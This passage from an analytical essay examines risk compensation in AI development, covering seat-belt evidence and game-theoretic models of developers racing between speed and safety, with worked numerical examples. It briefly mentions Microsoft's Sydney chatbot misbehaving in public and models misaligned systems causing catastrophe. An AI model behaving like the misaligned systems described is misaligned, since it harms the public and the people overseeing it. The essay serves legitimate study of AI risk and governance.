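The author concludes that a safety improvement typically leads the decision-maker to take enough extra risk to more than cancel the improvement when two conditions hold. The decision-maker must prefer no deployment to the catastrophe, and fear of the catastrophe must be keeping capability far below the level it would otherwise choose. One reader of the essay doubted that AI developers meet the second condition, which the reader called "meaningful restraint". If developers are already going about as fast as they can, safety research can't make them go faster, so it simply lowers the risk.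 The author largely agreed about the systems of the time, describing them as "neither very capable nor very dangerous", but expected restraint to become more common once developers could build systems that offered an enormous prize and carried a large risk of disaster.

I think the reader's point is the more useful one for judging a particular piece of research, because it suggests something to check.

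A developer that is withholding a much more powerful system because of safety worries may release it once the safety research is done. The research does not have this effect on a developer that would release the same system even without those worries.

Delay also reduces the effect of risk compensation, because a developer needs months or years to build the more capable system that better safety methods make attractive. Until then, its existing system is safer. The delay also makes risk compensation hard to observe. A researcher who published a method last month will not yet see developers speed up because of it, even if they eventually do.

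### When the developer misjudges the research

The developer in the model knows q exactly, which no real developer does. Suppose it believes that q is twice its true value and still fears a loss of 10. At a true q of 10, it chooses C = 10 and survival is 37%, whereas it would deploy nothing risky if it knew the true value. At a true q of 20, it chooses C = 30 and survival is 22%. Overconfidence makes every outcome worse, and more research still lowers survival.

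A mistake about how much the latest research achieved can change the direction of the effect. Suppose the true q goes from 20 to 40, and the developer judged the starting point correctly. The outcome depends on the new value it believes in:

| New q the developer believes in | C chosen | True survival (61% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 69% |
| 30 | 20 | 61% |
| 40 (correct) | 30 | 47% |
| 60 | 50 | 29% |

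The chance of survival improves only if the developer credits the research with less than half of what it achieved. The essay therefore favors safety work that people underrate. Taken to the extreme, this would mean doing the work in secret, but a developer can hardly use a method it doesn't know about.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how people can give a method too much credit. The method may work on present systems but fail on more capable ones, so people mistake a temporarily low risk for a permanently low one. The paper's example is Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine, which misbehaved in public. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make Sydney less blatantly misaligned. The paper suggests that Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world, because Sydney did little harm and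 made many more people aware of the problem. This judgement about public opinion is hard to test, and it would be a poor reason to leave a more dangerous system unfixed.

### The dangerous valley

As in the introduction's example with a prize of 80, research can also raise the expected cost of misalignment by making an unchanged system worth deploying. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem when society loses from the deployment. Even a selfish developer won't deploy a very badly aligned system, because the developer would lose by it. A very well aligned system is safe enough for everybody. A system in the range between them is safe enough for the developer to profit from deployment but too dangerous for society to benefit. Research that improves a very badly aligned system only enough to reach this range leaves society worse off.

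A system might have a fixed prize of 10, a loss to the developer of 10 and a total loss to society of 50. The developer would then deploy it if π were above 50%, but society would benefit only if π were above 83%.

| π | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Developer's choice | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | Holds back | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | Deploys | −14 |
| 80% | 6 | Deploys | −2 |
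| 90% | 8 | Deploys | 4 |

Research that raises π from 40% to 60% reduces social welfare by 14. The next improvement, to 80%, raises it by 12, although the system is still in the valley. This result is more encouraging than the one from the model in which the developer also chooses C, where the chance of survival can keep falling after the developer starts to deploy.

A developer with no rivals might not enter the valley. If it expects further research to bring π to 90% soon, it can wait and gain 8 instead of 2, so waiting is better unless the delay reduces the later gain by more than three-quarters. A developer has much less reason to wait if it expects someone else to deploy in the meantime.

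The argument assumes that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately, but Guest and colleagues note that an overconfident developer could enter the valley without realising it. They also apply the argument to anyone else who influences the decision. A regulator, or a public that had been pressing a company to hold back, may relax its opposition once a system looks moderately safe. A sufficiently capable model might also be dangerous before its release, so there may be another valley when a developer decides whether to start or continue training.

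Most of their remedies restrict who can act on the research and leave the research itself unchanged. Governments could require a licence for risky deployments, which would let a regulator refuse a system with a π of 60% in the example above. Controls on large computing clusters and better protection against the theft of model weights would reduce the number of people who could take society into the valley on their own. Guest and his co-authors remain confident that alignment work can be very beneficial overall. They list the valley third among four ways it might backfire, ordered roughly by how much harm they expect from each, though they did not attempt a rigorous ranking.

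### Car safety rules and seat belts

Nobody has measured risk compensation among AI developers, although training models on human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. The best-known evidence comes from car safety. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels.

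The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effect of these rules in 1975. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), he recalls asking his research assistant to compare the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules. The assistant found no benefit. Peltzman concluded that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more recklessly, and that additional deaths among people outside the cars fully offset the lives saved inside them. The result he stated most confidently, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

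Other researchers soon disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had used unsuitable combined death rates and poor proxies for what he wanted to measure. When Robertson corrected the model and accounted separately for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, the results suggested that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no evidence of riskier driving. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

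Some economists reached conclusions in between. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct protection from the devices far outweighed it. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, found an offset large enough to matter, though their estimates were imprecise. Most tests of the idea have found some offsetting behaviour, according to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, but they relied on aggregate figures. These figures reflect many changes at once, from new roads to new drinking laws, so it is hard to isolate how drivers respond to a safer car.

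Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had a better way to isolate drivers' response. American states adopted seat-belt laws at different times from December 1984 onwards, so they could compare changes across states, using data on belt use and deaths from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom seat belts don't directly protect. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die.

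In a simple comparison, states with more seat belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, perhaps because people buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore controlled for lasting differences between states and used only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws could explain. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11. A 10% rise in belt use reduced deaths among car occupants by about 1.3% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars.

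A finding of no significant effect does not rule out a small one. For the same 10% increase in belt use, the study's margin of error for deaths among people outside cars runs from a fall of about 2.8% to a rise of about 2.0%. About 35,000 occupants died each year, compared with about 5,000 people outside cars, so even the worst case in that range would mean about 100 extra deaths outside cars, against roughly 450 fewer inside them. The occupant figure already includes any occupant deaths caused by careless driving. A full offset therefore looks very unlikely for seat belts, but a partial one remains possible.

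Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with added data up to 2019, during which time 21 more states strengthened their laws. They also used newer statistical methods that allow a law's effect to vary between states and over time. The stronger laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, while the effect of the weaker ones depended on the method. The main results showed no increase in deaths outside cars, but there were a few exceptions. For example, when populous states were given more weight, switching from a weak law to a strong one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions of the analysis.

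### From drivers to AI developers

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, and that the safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. *Notes on risk compensation* also cites especially strong evidence from American stock-car racing, and suggests that racing drivers behave differently from ordinary drivers because they have more to gain from extra risk. A racing driver may win by going slightly faster, while a commuter who drives as recklessly as possible arrives only slightly earlier.

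An AI developer is probably more like the racing driver if it would gain much more from deploying a more capable system and fear of a catastrophe keeps it from doing so. A company selling a customer-service chatbot that already does everything its customers want is more like the commuter. The seat-belt studies are therefore weak evidence against risk compensation at the frontier of AI, even though they are much better than Peltzman's.

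The Formula One drivers also responded more strongly to changes that made accidents survivable than to safety changes in general. The nearest equivalent in AI is containment, which reduces D. But a stronger cockpit protects the driver, who chooses the speed, while containment may mostly protect people outside the company. A developer that bears little of the damage gains little from better containment, so it may respond less than a driver would.

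Other differences make developers more likely than ordinary drivers to compensate. A seat-belt law makes many people wear belts they didn't ask for and may hardly think about afterwards, whereas a developer studies a safety method before adopting it and can plan the next system around it. Traffic and speed limits also restrict what a driver can do with a safer car, but a developer can train a model far more capable than its last one.

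Cohen and Einav could compare 51 jurisdictions over 15 years and count thousands of deaths. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, they all read the same research, and a misalignment catastrophe has never happened. To measure risk compensation in AI, researchers would have to study release decisions instead and estimate what each company would have deployed without the safety research.

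## How competing developers choose between speed and safety

In a race, a developer may take more risk even when extra capability is worth nothing in itself, because it wants to finish first. Without rivals, it takes more risk only if a more powerful system is worth more to it. Economists and political scientists have modelled this choice as a division of effort between winning and safety. In some of their models, safety research lowers the risk of disaster, while in others it leaves the risk unchanged or raises it. Much depends on how far a developer can advance in the race by neglecting safety.

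### Safety that costs ground in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level, π, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). As in earlier sections, π is the chance that a team's system does not cause a disaster if that team wins. The team with the highest score, c − π, wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

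A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins with a safe system, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team that drops all its precautions gains one point of score. If μ is 1, that point lets the weakest possible team match the strongest possible team that takes every precaution. If μ is 10, it closes only a tenth of the capability gap between them. A higher μ therefore means a lower safety tax. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, notes that firms probably give up a smaller proportion of their score to reach a given level of safety when μ is higher.

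Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors think this lack of knowledge is close to the real situation, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. If both teams choose a safety level of 80%, either can benefit by lowering its own. Lowering it by one percentage point raises the team's chance of winning by one point, and winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, so the team gains 0.008. It also gives up 0.005, because its system is one point less safe in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams continue to benefit from cutting safety until both reach 50%, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

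In general, the safety level in this case is

π = μ / (en)

where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team pays for its lower safety only when it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. With five teams instead of two, the safety level in the example falls from 50% to 20%. More enmity makes winning more valuable, which has the same effect. A higher μ makes the race safer, because cutting corners gains less. Armstrong and colleagues think that μ is mostly a fact about the technology, and suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking gains little.

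The damage from a disaster, D, also affects the safety level teams choose, although it doesn't appear in the formula. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing the race compared with how much it minds a disaster, so containment that makes disasters less harmful raises e. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to a team, a rival's success is worth 50 to it, and a disaster costs it 100. On the model's scale, e is then 0.25. If μ is 0.4, two teams choose a safety level of 80%, and the expected cost of misalignment to each is 20 (20% of 100). If better containment cuts D to 50, e rises to 0.33, the teams choose a safety level of 60%, and the expected cost is still 20 (40% of 50).

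### What rivals know about each other

Teams that know more can behave more dangerously. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut their precautions most, since they have little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams and e = 1, a team sets its safety level at half its capability, up to a maximum safety level of 1.

If every capability is public, the leader worries only about the team in second place. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader's safety level is 0.6, a rival can overtake it by dropping to just under 0.4. Overtaking is worth about 0.4 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the rival overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4, where overtaking and letting the leader win are each worth 0.2 to the rival. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity,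 and a leader with a small lead takes very few precautions.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to the two levels of enmity that Armstrong and colleagues plot.

| | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
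| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about capabilities. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

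These results depend on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) instead let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Making capabilities public leads developers who are far apart to compete less and those who are close to race harder. The second effect dominates only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, the outcome is often safer when capabilities are public than when they are private.

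The later version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), also finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. That seems plausible, since a developer gains less from cutting corners if a rival might win by luck anyway. AI developers can make progress in several ways, including through more computing power and better algorithms, so the assumption that the slightest lead always wins is probably too strict for AI races.

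The 2022 draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the losers' systems contribute more to the risk. This is because losers tend to be the weaker developers, who take the fewest precautions, and because each developer is tempted to leave the effort to the others when safety depends on everyone.

### A breakthrough that leaves the risk where it was

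In Armstrong's race between teams, reducing the performance that teams give up for safety always helps. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical case in which it doesn't. Researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government. Several years later, the deployed systems are as risky as before.

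The app, which Modeling Cooperation built with the political scientist Robert Trager, is based on a model by Trager and four co-authors. Modeling Cooperation explains the puzzle as risk compensation under competition. Each developer chooses a point on a curve showing the highest performance available at each level of safety. The breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but developers can use the gain to build more powerful systems and outcompete one another.

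In a simplified example with invented numbers, two developers compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If the winner's system causes a disaster, the winner gets no prize and both developers lose 1. A developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, so one with a performance of 30 has a 60% chance of beating one with a performance of 20. Each unit of the winner's performance adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster. In equilibrium, both developers choose a performance of 20, the risk of disaster is 20%, and each developer's expected payoff is 0.2.

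A breakthrough now halves the risk that each unit of performance adds. If both developers stayed at 20, the risk would fall to 10% and each could expect a payoff of 0.35. But if the first developer raises its performance to 30, it wins more often and can expect 0.38, while the second can expect only 0.23. The second does better by also moving to 30, where each can expect 0.275. Each can still gain a little by going further, so they stop only at 40, where the risk is 20% and each can again expect 0.2. Their systems are twice as powerful as before the breakthrough, but neither developer is better off and the systems are no safer.

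The cancellation is exact because only relative performance decides who wins, and the prize is always 1, however powerful the winning system is. When the risk per unit of performance halves and both developers double their performance, every payoff stays the same.

As with a single developer, the outcome changes at a limit beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Suppose it is 50 in the example:

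| Risk added by each unit of performance | Risk if both had stayed at 20 | Performance they choose | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 40 | 20% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 50 | 20% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 50 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50 | 5% |

Research doesn't lower the actual risk until it has cut the risk per unit by 60%. After that, every further improvement makes the deployed systems safer. Developers who don't worry about safety would be at the boundary from the start, so Modeling Cooperation suggests that safety improvements may be most useful for them. For companies that are already somewhat careful, only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help. The group adds that a safety improvement could also help researchers push the boundary outwards, and developers would then offset part of the gain.

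A breakthrough can also raise the risk, but only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular kind of rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation thinks this combination is highly unlikely in practice. In the example, one such rule bases the chance of winning on the size of the lead, not on relative performance. Suppose a lead of ten units always adds 12.5 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning, and there is no performance boundary. The two developers again start at a performance of 20 and a risk of 20%. When the breakthrough halves the risk per unit, both increase their performance to 120, and the risk rises to 60%. Each then expects to lose 0.4, but either would lose more by slowing down alone.

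The two models give different results because research makes safety easier in different ways in each. In Armstrong's race, a developer gains less ground by giving up a point of safety. In the second model, the breakthrough makes any given system safer but also increases the benefit of accepting more risk, so an extra percentage point of risk that used to add one unit of performance now adds two. Research that cuts a three-month safety test to a week is closer to the first model, because a developer that skips the test now saves only a week. A training method that works just as well on more powerful systems is closer to the second.

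### When safety gets harder as performance rises

Jensen and colleagues let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Their model has one equation for each use:

performance p = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

safety odds s = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × p^(−θ)

The safety odds are the chance that a developer's system is safe divided by the chance that it isn't, so odds of 4 mean π is 80%. B and A measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and β and α measure how well each responds to more computing power. θ is the safety tax from the introduction, or how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is again its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses.

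Suppose two identical developers each halve the computing power they spend on performance and safety. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, safety odds of 4 rise to 5.7, because lower-performing systems are easier to make safe. With θ at 0.5, the odds fall to 3.4, because the loss of safety work outweighs that benefit. Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price for computing power likewise makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. If research lowered θ below α/β, falling computing costs would therefore make races safer instead of more dangerous.

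Safety research can also raise A, so that the same spending on safety achieves more. Suppose two identical developers have α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1, and a disaster would harm each of them as much as winning the prize would benefit them. If A is such that each system starts with a 10% risk, each developer spends 60% of its computing power on safety. Doubling A would lower the risk to 5.3% if spending stayed the same. But in the model's new equilibrium, each developer spends only 43% on safety and the risk is 7.2%, so about two-fifths of the improvement is lost.

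Giving one developer cheaper computing power can raise or lower the risk. A small subsidy may just intensify the race, but a large enough one leaves the other developers practically unable to compete, so the subsidised developer can be very safe and still win. This second result assumes that the developer wants only to win the prize. A developer that also valued performance for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance instead.

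Developers' beliefs about how hard safety is to achieve also matter. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the other does, it is better to subsidise the more worried developer. If their beliefs are more alike, subsidising the more worried developer can make the outcome worse, because the other cuts corners on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, so the claims describe patterns in the results and are not mathematically proven. The model also doesn't let a developer leave the race.

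### Leaders, laggards and enmity

States often trade safety against strategic advantage. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that this raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), uses this example to introduce a model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology.

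Unlike the earlier models, theirs runs over many periods and allows a state to wait. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by a level at the end of each period. A state at the top level can deploy safely and is certain to win unless its rival has also reached that level. A state below the top level can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The payoff is 0 for winning and −e for losing, but both states receive −1 if there is a disaster.

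In this model, safety research lowers the chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version. The table shows how likely the race is to end in disaster when one state starts a level ahead. Its figures come from the model's equations and use the settings from Stafford and colleagues' charts, where the weaker version has a 5% risk and each state has a 25% chance of advancing each period.

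| Risk of each deployment of the most powerful version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 3.7% | 30% |
| 19% | 9.6% | 20% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

In the first row with low enmity, both states wait. If the laggard catches up before the leader reaches the top level, both deploy the weaker version. When research lowers the risk to 19%, the leader deploys the weaker version at once, and both states use their most powerful version if they draw level. At 16%, both deploy the most powerful version immediately. Stafford and colleagues put these changes at risks of roughly 20% and 17%. Below 17%, both states already deploy their most powerful version immediately, so every further reduction in risk makes the race safer. But even at 6%, the overall risk is higher than it was at the start.

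With high enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version even when its risk is 28%, so research helps in every row of the table. Stafford and colleagues find that safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk when the rivals are more hostile. But in their model, more enmity never lowers the risk itself and often raises it. The table shows a best case, because when the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the safest one, and real rivals might not settle on it.

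The leader's advantage can make the race safer or more dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard tends to wait, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning with its current technology, it takes risks to try to win. Catching up would reduce those risks, because the laggard could then achieve the same performance more safely. This second case is consistent with the experiment in the introduction, in which falling behind drove participants towards unsafe development.

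Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider withholding small safety improvements until they can make a powerful technology much safer. They also suggest working on a less powerful version, so that states use it instead. However, in the table's first row with low enmity, neither state would deploy anything before reaching the top level if the weaker version had a risk above 7.5%, so research that cut this risk from 10% to 5% would raise the overall risk from zero to 3.7%.

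### More firms and a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

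If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Part of the reason may be that, as in Armstrong's race model, a firm with many rivals seldom wins and so seldom suffers from its own lack of safety.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. As an invented example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe means a loss of 200 for every firm. With few firms, the risk of catastrophe might be 20%, and the winner can expect 80 − 40, or 40. With many firms, the risk might be 40%, and the winner can expect 60 − 80, or −20. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets a rival build it can expect −80, because it still bears the risk of catastrophe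 and has no chance of gaining the 100. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources make AGI safer when it arrives, and above it they make it more dangerous. This is probably because firms in a small market expect to gain a lot from AGI and would lose that gain in a catastrophe, so they put enough of the extra resources into safety to outweigh the added speed. In a crowded market, a firm doesn't expect to gain from AGI and mainly wants to avoid losing to a rival, so it puts a disproportionate share of the extra resources into speed.

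A grant of computing power meant to support safety work could therefore reduce the risk with three firms and raise it with ten, if the critical number of firms lay in between. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can benefit from committing to slower, safer development. If one firm can convince the others that it will slow down, they should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it.

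Safety research might move a market across the critical point. In the example, lowering the risk from 40% to 30% would raise the value of winning from −20 to 10, as long as the firms didn't speed up in response. With that value positive again, extra resources would make AGI safer.

### How large the saving must be

In these models, research most reliably encourages safety when it reduces what a developer gains by being unsafe. In Armstrong's race, teams differ in capability, and safety slows them down. If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses total safety when the slowdown is no more than the range in capability divided by en, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. At maximum enmity (e = 1), that limit is half the range for two teams and a fifth for five. If the teams know their capabilities, some risk of disaster remains however small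 the slowdown. For two teams at maximum enmity, a slowdown of a quarter of the range leaves a risk of 8% when each knows only its own capability, and 23% when each knows both.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, describe a race in which a smaller gain from cutting corners may not be enough. Each developer either always follows safety precautions or always ignores them, and tends to copy whichever strategy does well. Ignoring them makes a developer s times as fast, but it may cause a disaster that wipes out its own gains. In a short race for a large prize, unsafe development spreads, although everyone would do better if all were safe, when the chance of disaster is between

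1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, this range is 33% to 78%. If the chance of disaster is 75%, research that cut the speed advantage from 50% to 10% would lower the top of the range to 70%, and safe development would spread instead. No reduction in the speed advantage would be enough at a 60% chance of disaster, because the top of the range never falls below 67%. Even a slight lead wins the whole prize in this model, so developers always have some incentive to skip safety.

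Research that lowers the chance of disaster without changing the speed advantage can lead developers here to switch from safe to unsafe development, as they would if it reduced the chance from 80% to 60%. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that unsafe development is less common when some developers have many more connections than others, as in real industries, so these thresholds apply best to competitors with similar numbers of connections.

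Research that makes powerful systems safer has to achieve much more before it helps careful developers. The example with a performance boundary required a cut of more than 60%, and in Stafford's race with low enmity, even a fall from 28% to 6% was not enough.

Nobody has measured μ, θ or the performance boundary for real AI developers. Chen and colleagues' tests of training methods give some evidence that developers can make models safer with little loss of performance, but a developer deciding whether to skip a precaution also needs to know how much time skipping it would gain over rivals. Researchers could measure this by recording how many weeks a precaution adds to a release and comparing that delay with the usual time between competing models' releases.

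## Why a shared catastrophe may not deter the first to deploy

Tan argues that when two rivals each have a system ready to deploy, the size of a catastrophe that would hit them both gives neither a reason to wait. Tan's model, released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, mainly concerns the United States and China, but the same reasoning would apply to any two rivals who would share a disaster but not the prize.

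### How the shared loss drops out

The side that deploys first is the leader, and it pays a cost, I, to deploy. If its system is aligned, the leader keeps the prize, V, except for the follower's share, S. If the system is misaligned, each side loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of misalignment, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, because the follower suffers the catastrophe even though it deployed nothing. A side that is sure its rival will deploy cares only about how much better it is to lead than to follow. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the loss:

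(1 − 2S)πV − I

Suppose the system has a 90% chance of being safe, the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the follower gets no share of the prize, and each side loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are invented. The leader's expected payoff is −20 and the follower's is −100, so leading is better by 80. If each side lost a million in a catastrophe, the expected payoffs would be −99,920 and −100,000, and leading would still be better by 80.

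Setting this difference to zero gives the preemption threshold:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This formula omits D but includes π, because the leader collects the prize only if its system is aligned. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for policy readers, therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes that the rational move is to ignore the risk. Racers in the model ignore how bad a catastrophe would be, but its probability affects what they can expect to win. The effect is small when deployment costs little compared with the prize, and if deployment cost nothing, they would deploy for any prize.

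Tan contrasts the decision to deploy first with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, provided that its rival also fears retaliation. Because waiting avoids the loss D, that loss counts against attacking, and a more destructive war requires a larger gain to justify an attack. A developer that waits has no such protection if its rival deploys.

Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty to a rival with an aligned system, but the payoffs leave out this loss when S is zero. The follower then gets zero, the same as if nobody had deployed. If coming second to an aligned system lowered the follower's payoff by an extra 5, the preemption threshold would be 5 lower.

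### What research does to the thresholds

Leading can be better than following and still be worse than no deployment by anyone. Setting the leader's own payoff to zero gives its break-even threshold:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The loss stays in this formula because a catastrophe can't happen if nobody deploys. When the prize falls between the preemption threshold and the break-even threshold, each side would deploy to avoid coming second, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result for crowded markets through different reasoning.

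The social threshold counts both sides' payoffs together. The prize counts once, however they divide it, but the loss counts twice:

V = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

This formula includes only the two rivals, so the threshold for the whole world would be higher if the catastrophe also harmed other people. The next table shows how research changes all three thresholds when deployment costs 10 and the winner takes everything.

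| Chance of being safe and loss to each side | Preemption threshold | Leader's break-even threshold | Social threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.5, D = 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 2,020 |
| π = 0.9, D = 1,000 | 11.1 | 122 | 233 |
| π = 0.95, D = 1,000 | 10.5 | 63 | 116 |
| π = 0.9, D = 500 | 11.1 | 67 | 122 |

When research raises π from 0.5 to 0.9, the minimum prize for which racers deploy falls from 20 to 11.1. If the prize is 15, the research therefore causes a deployment that would not otherwise have happened. But the width of the suicide region also shrinks from 1,000 to 111, so a much smaller range of prizes leads to ruinous deployments.

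At high levels of safety, further research hardly affects the racers. Halving the remaining risk from 10% to 5% lowers the preemption threshold by about 5% and the break-even threshold by almost half. Better containment, which reduces D, has no effect on the preemption threshold. A single developer took more risk when containment improved, but racers in Tan's model don't, because the damage wasn't deterring them.

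Cheaper precautions have the opposite effect, lowering the preemption threshold by a larger proportion than the break-even threshold. Suppose legally required safety tests make up half of the cost of 10, and research makes them almost free. With π at 0.9 and D at 1,000, the preemption threshold halves to 5.6, while the break-even threshold falls only from 122 to 117.

Tan's proof that the suicide region exists contains an error. It gives the condition as D > (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π), which cannot follow from the two thresholds, because neither of them contains V. Requiring the preemption threshold to be lower than the break-even threshold gives a different condition, for any S below one half:

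D > I × S / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

Kapelko (2026) derives the same condition in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. When S is zero, Tan's printed version of the condition tests whether a particular prize is below the break-even threshold, not whether the region exists. Tan's next proposition also subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order. Neither error affects the thresholds or the conclusion that a larger D widens the region.

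If the winner takes everything, the right-hand side of the corrected condition is zero, so the region exists as long as there is any chance of catastrophe. If the follower keeps a tenth of the prize, the region closes when π passes 99.875%, where all three thresholds are equal. On Tan's learning curve, with the safety learning rate λ at 0.2 a year, developers would need about 33 years of research to reach that level.

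### How much research would change the decision

Suppose the prize is 500, with the other numbers as before. Racers deploy once π passes 0.02, when the system is still 98% likely to cause a catastrophe. The leader breaks even from deployment when π is 0.67, and the two sides together break even when it is 0.80.

| π | Leader's payoff if it deploys | Follower's payoff | Both together | What racers do |
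|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −995 | −990 | −1,985 | Hold back, so each gets 0 |
| 10% | −860 | −900 | −1,760 | Deploy |
| 50% | −260 | −500 | −760 | Deploy |
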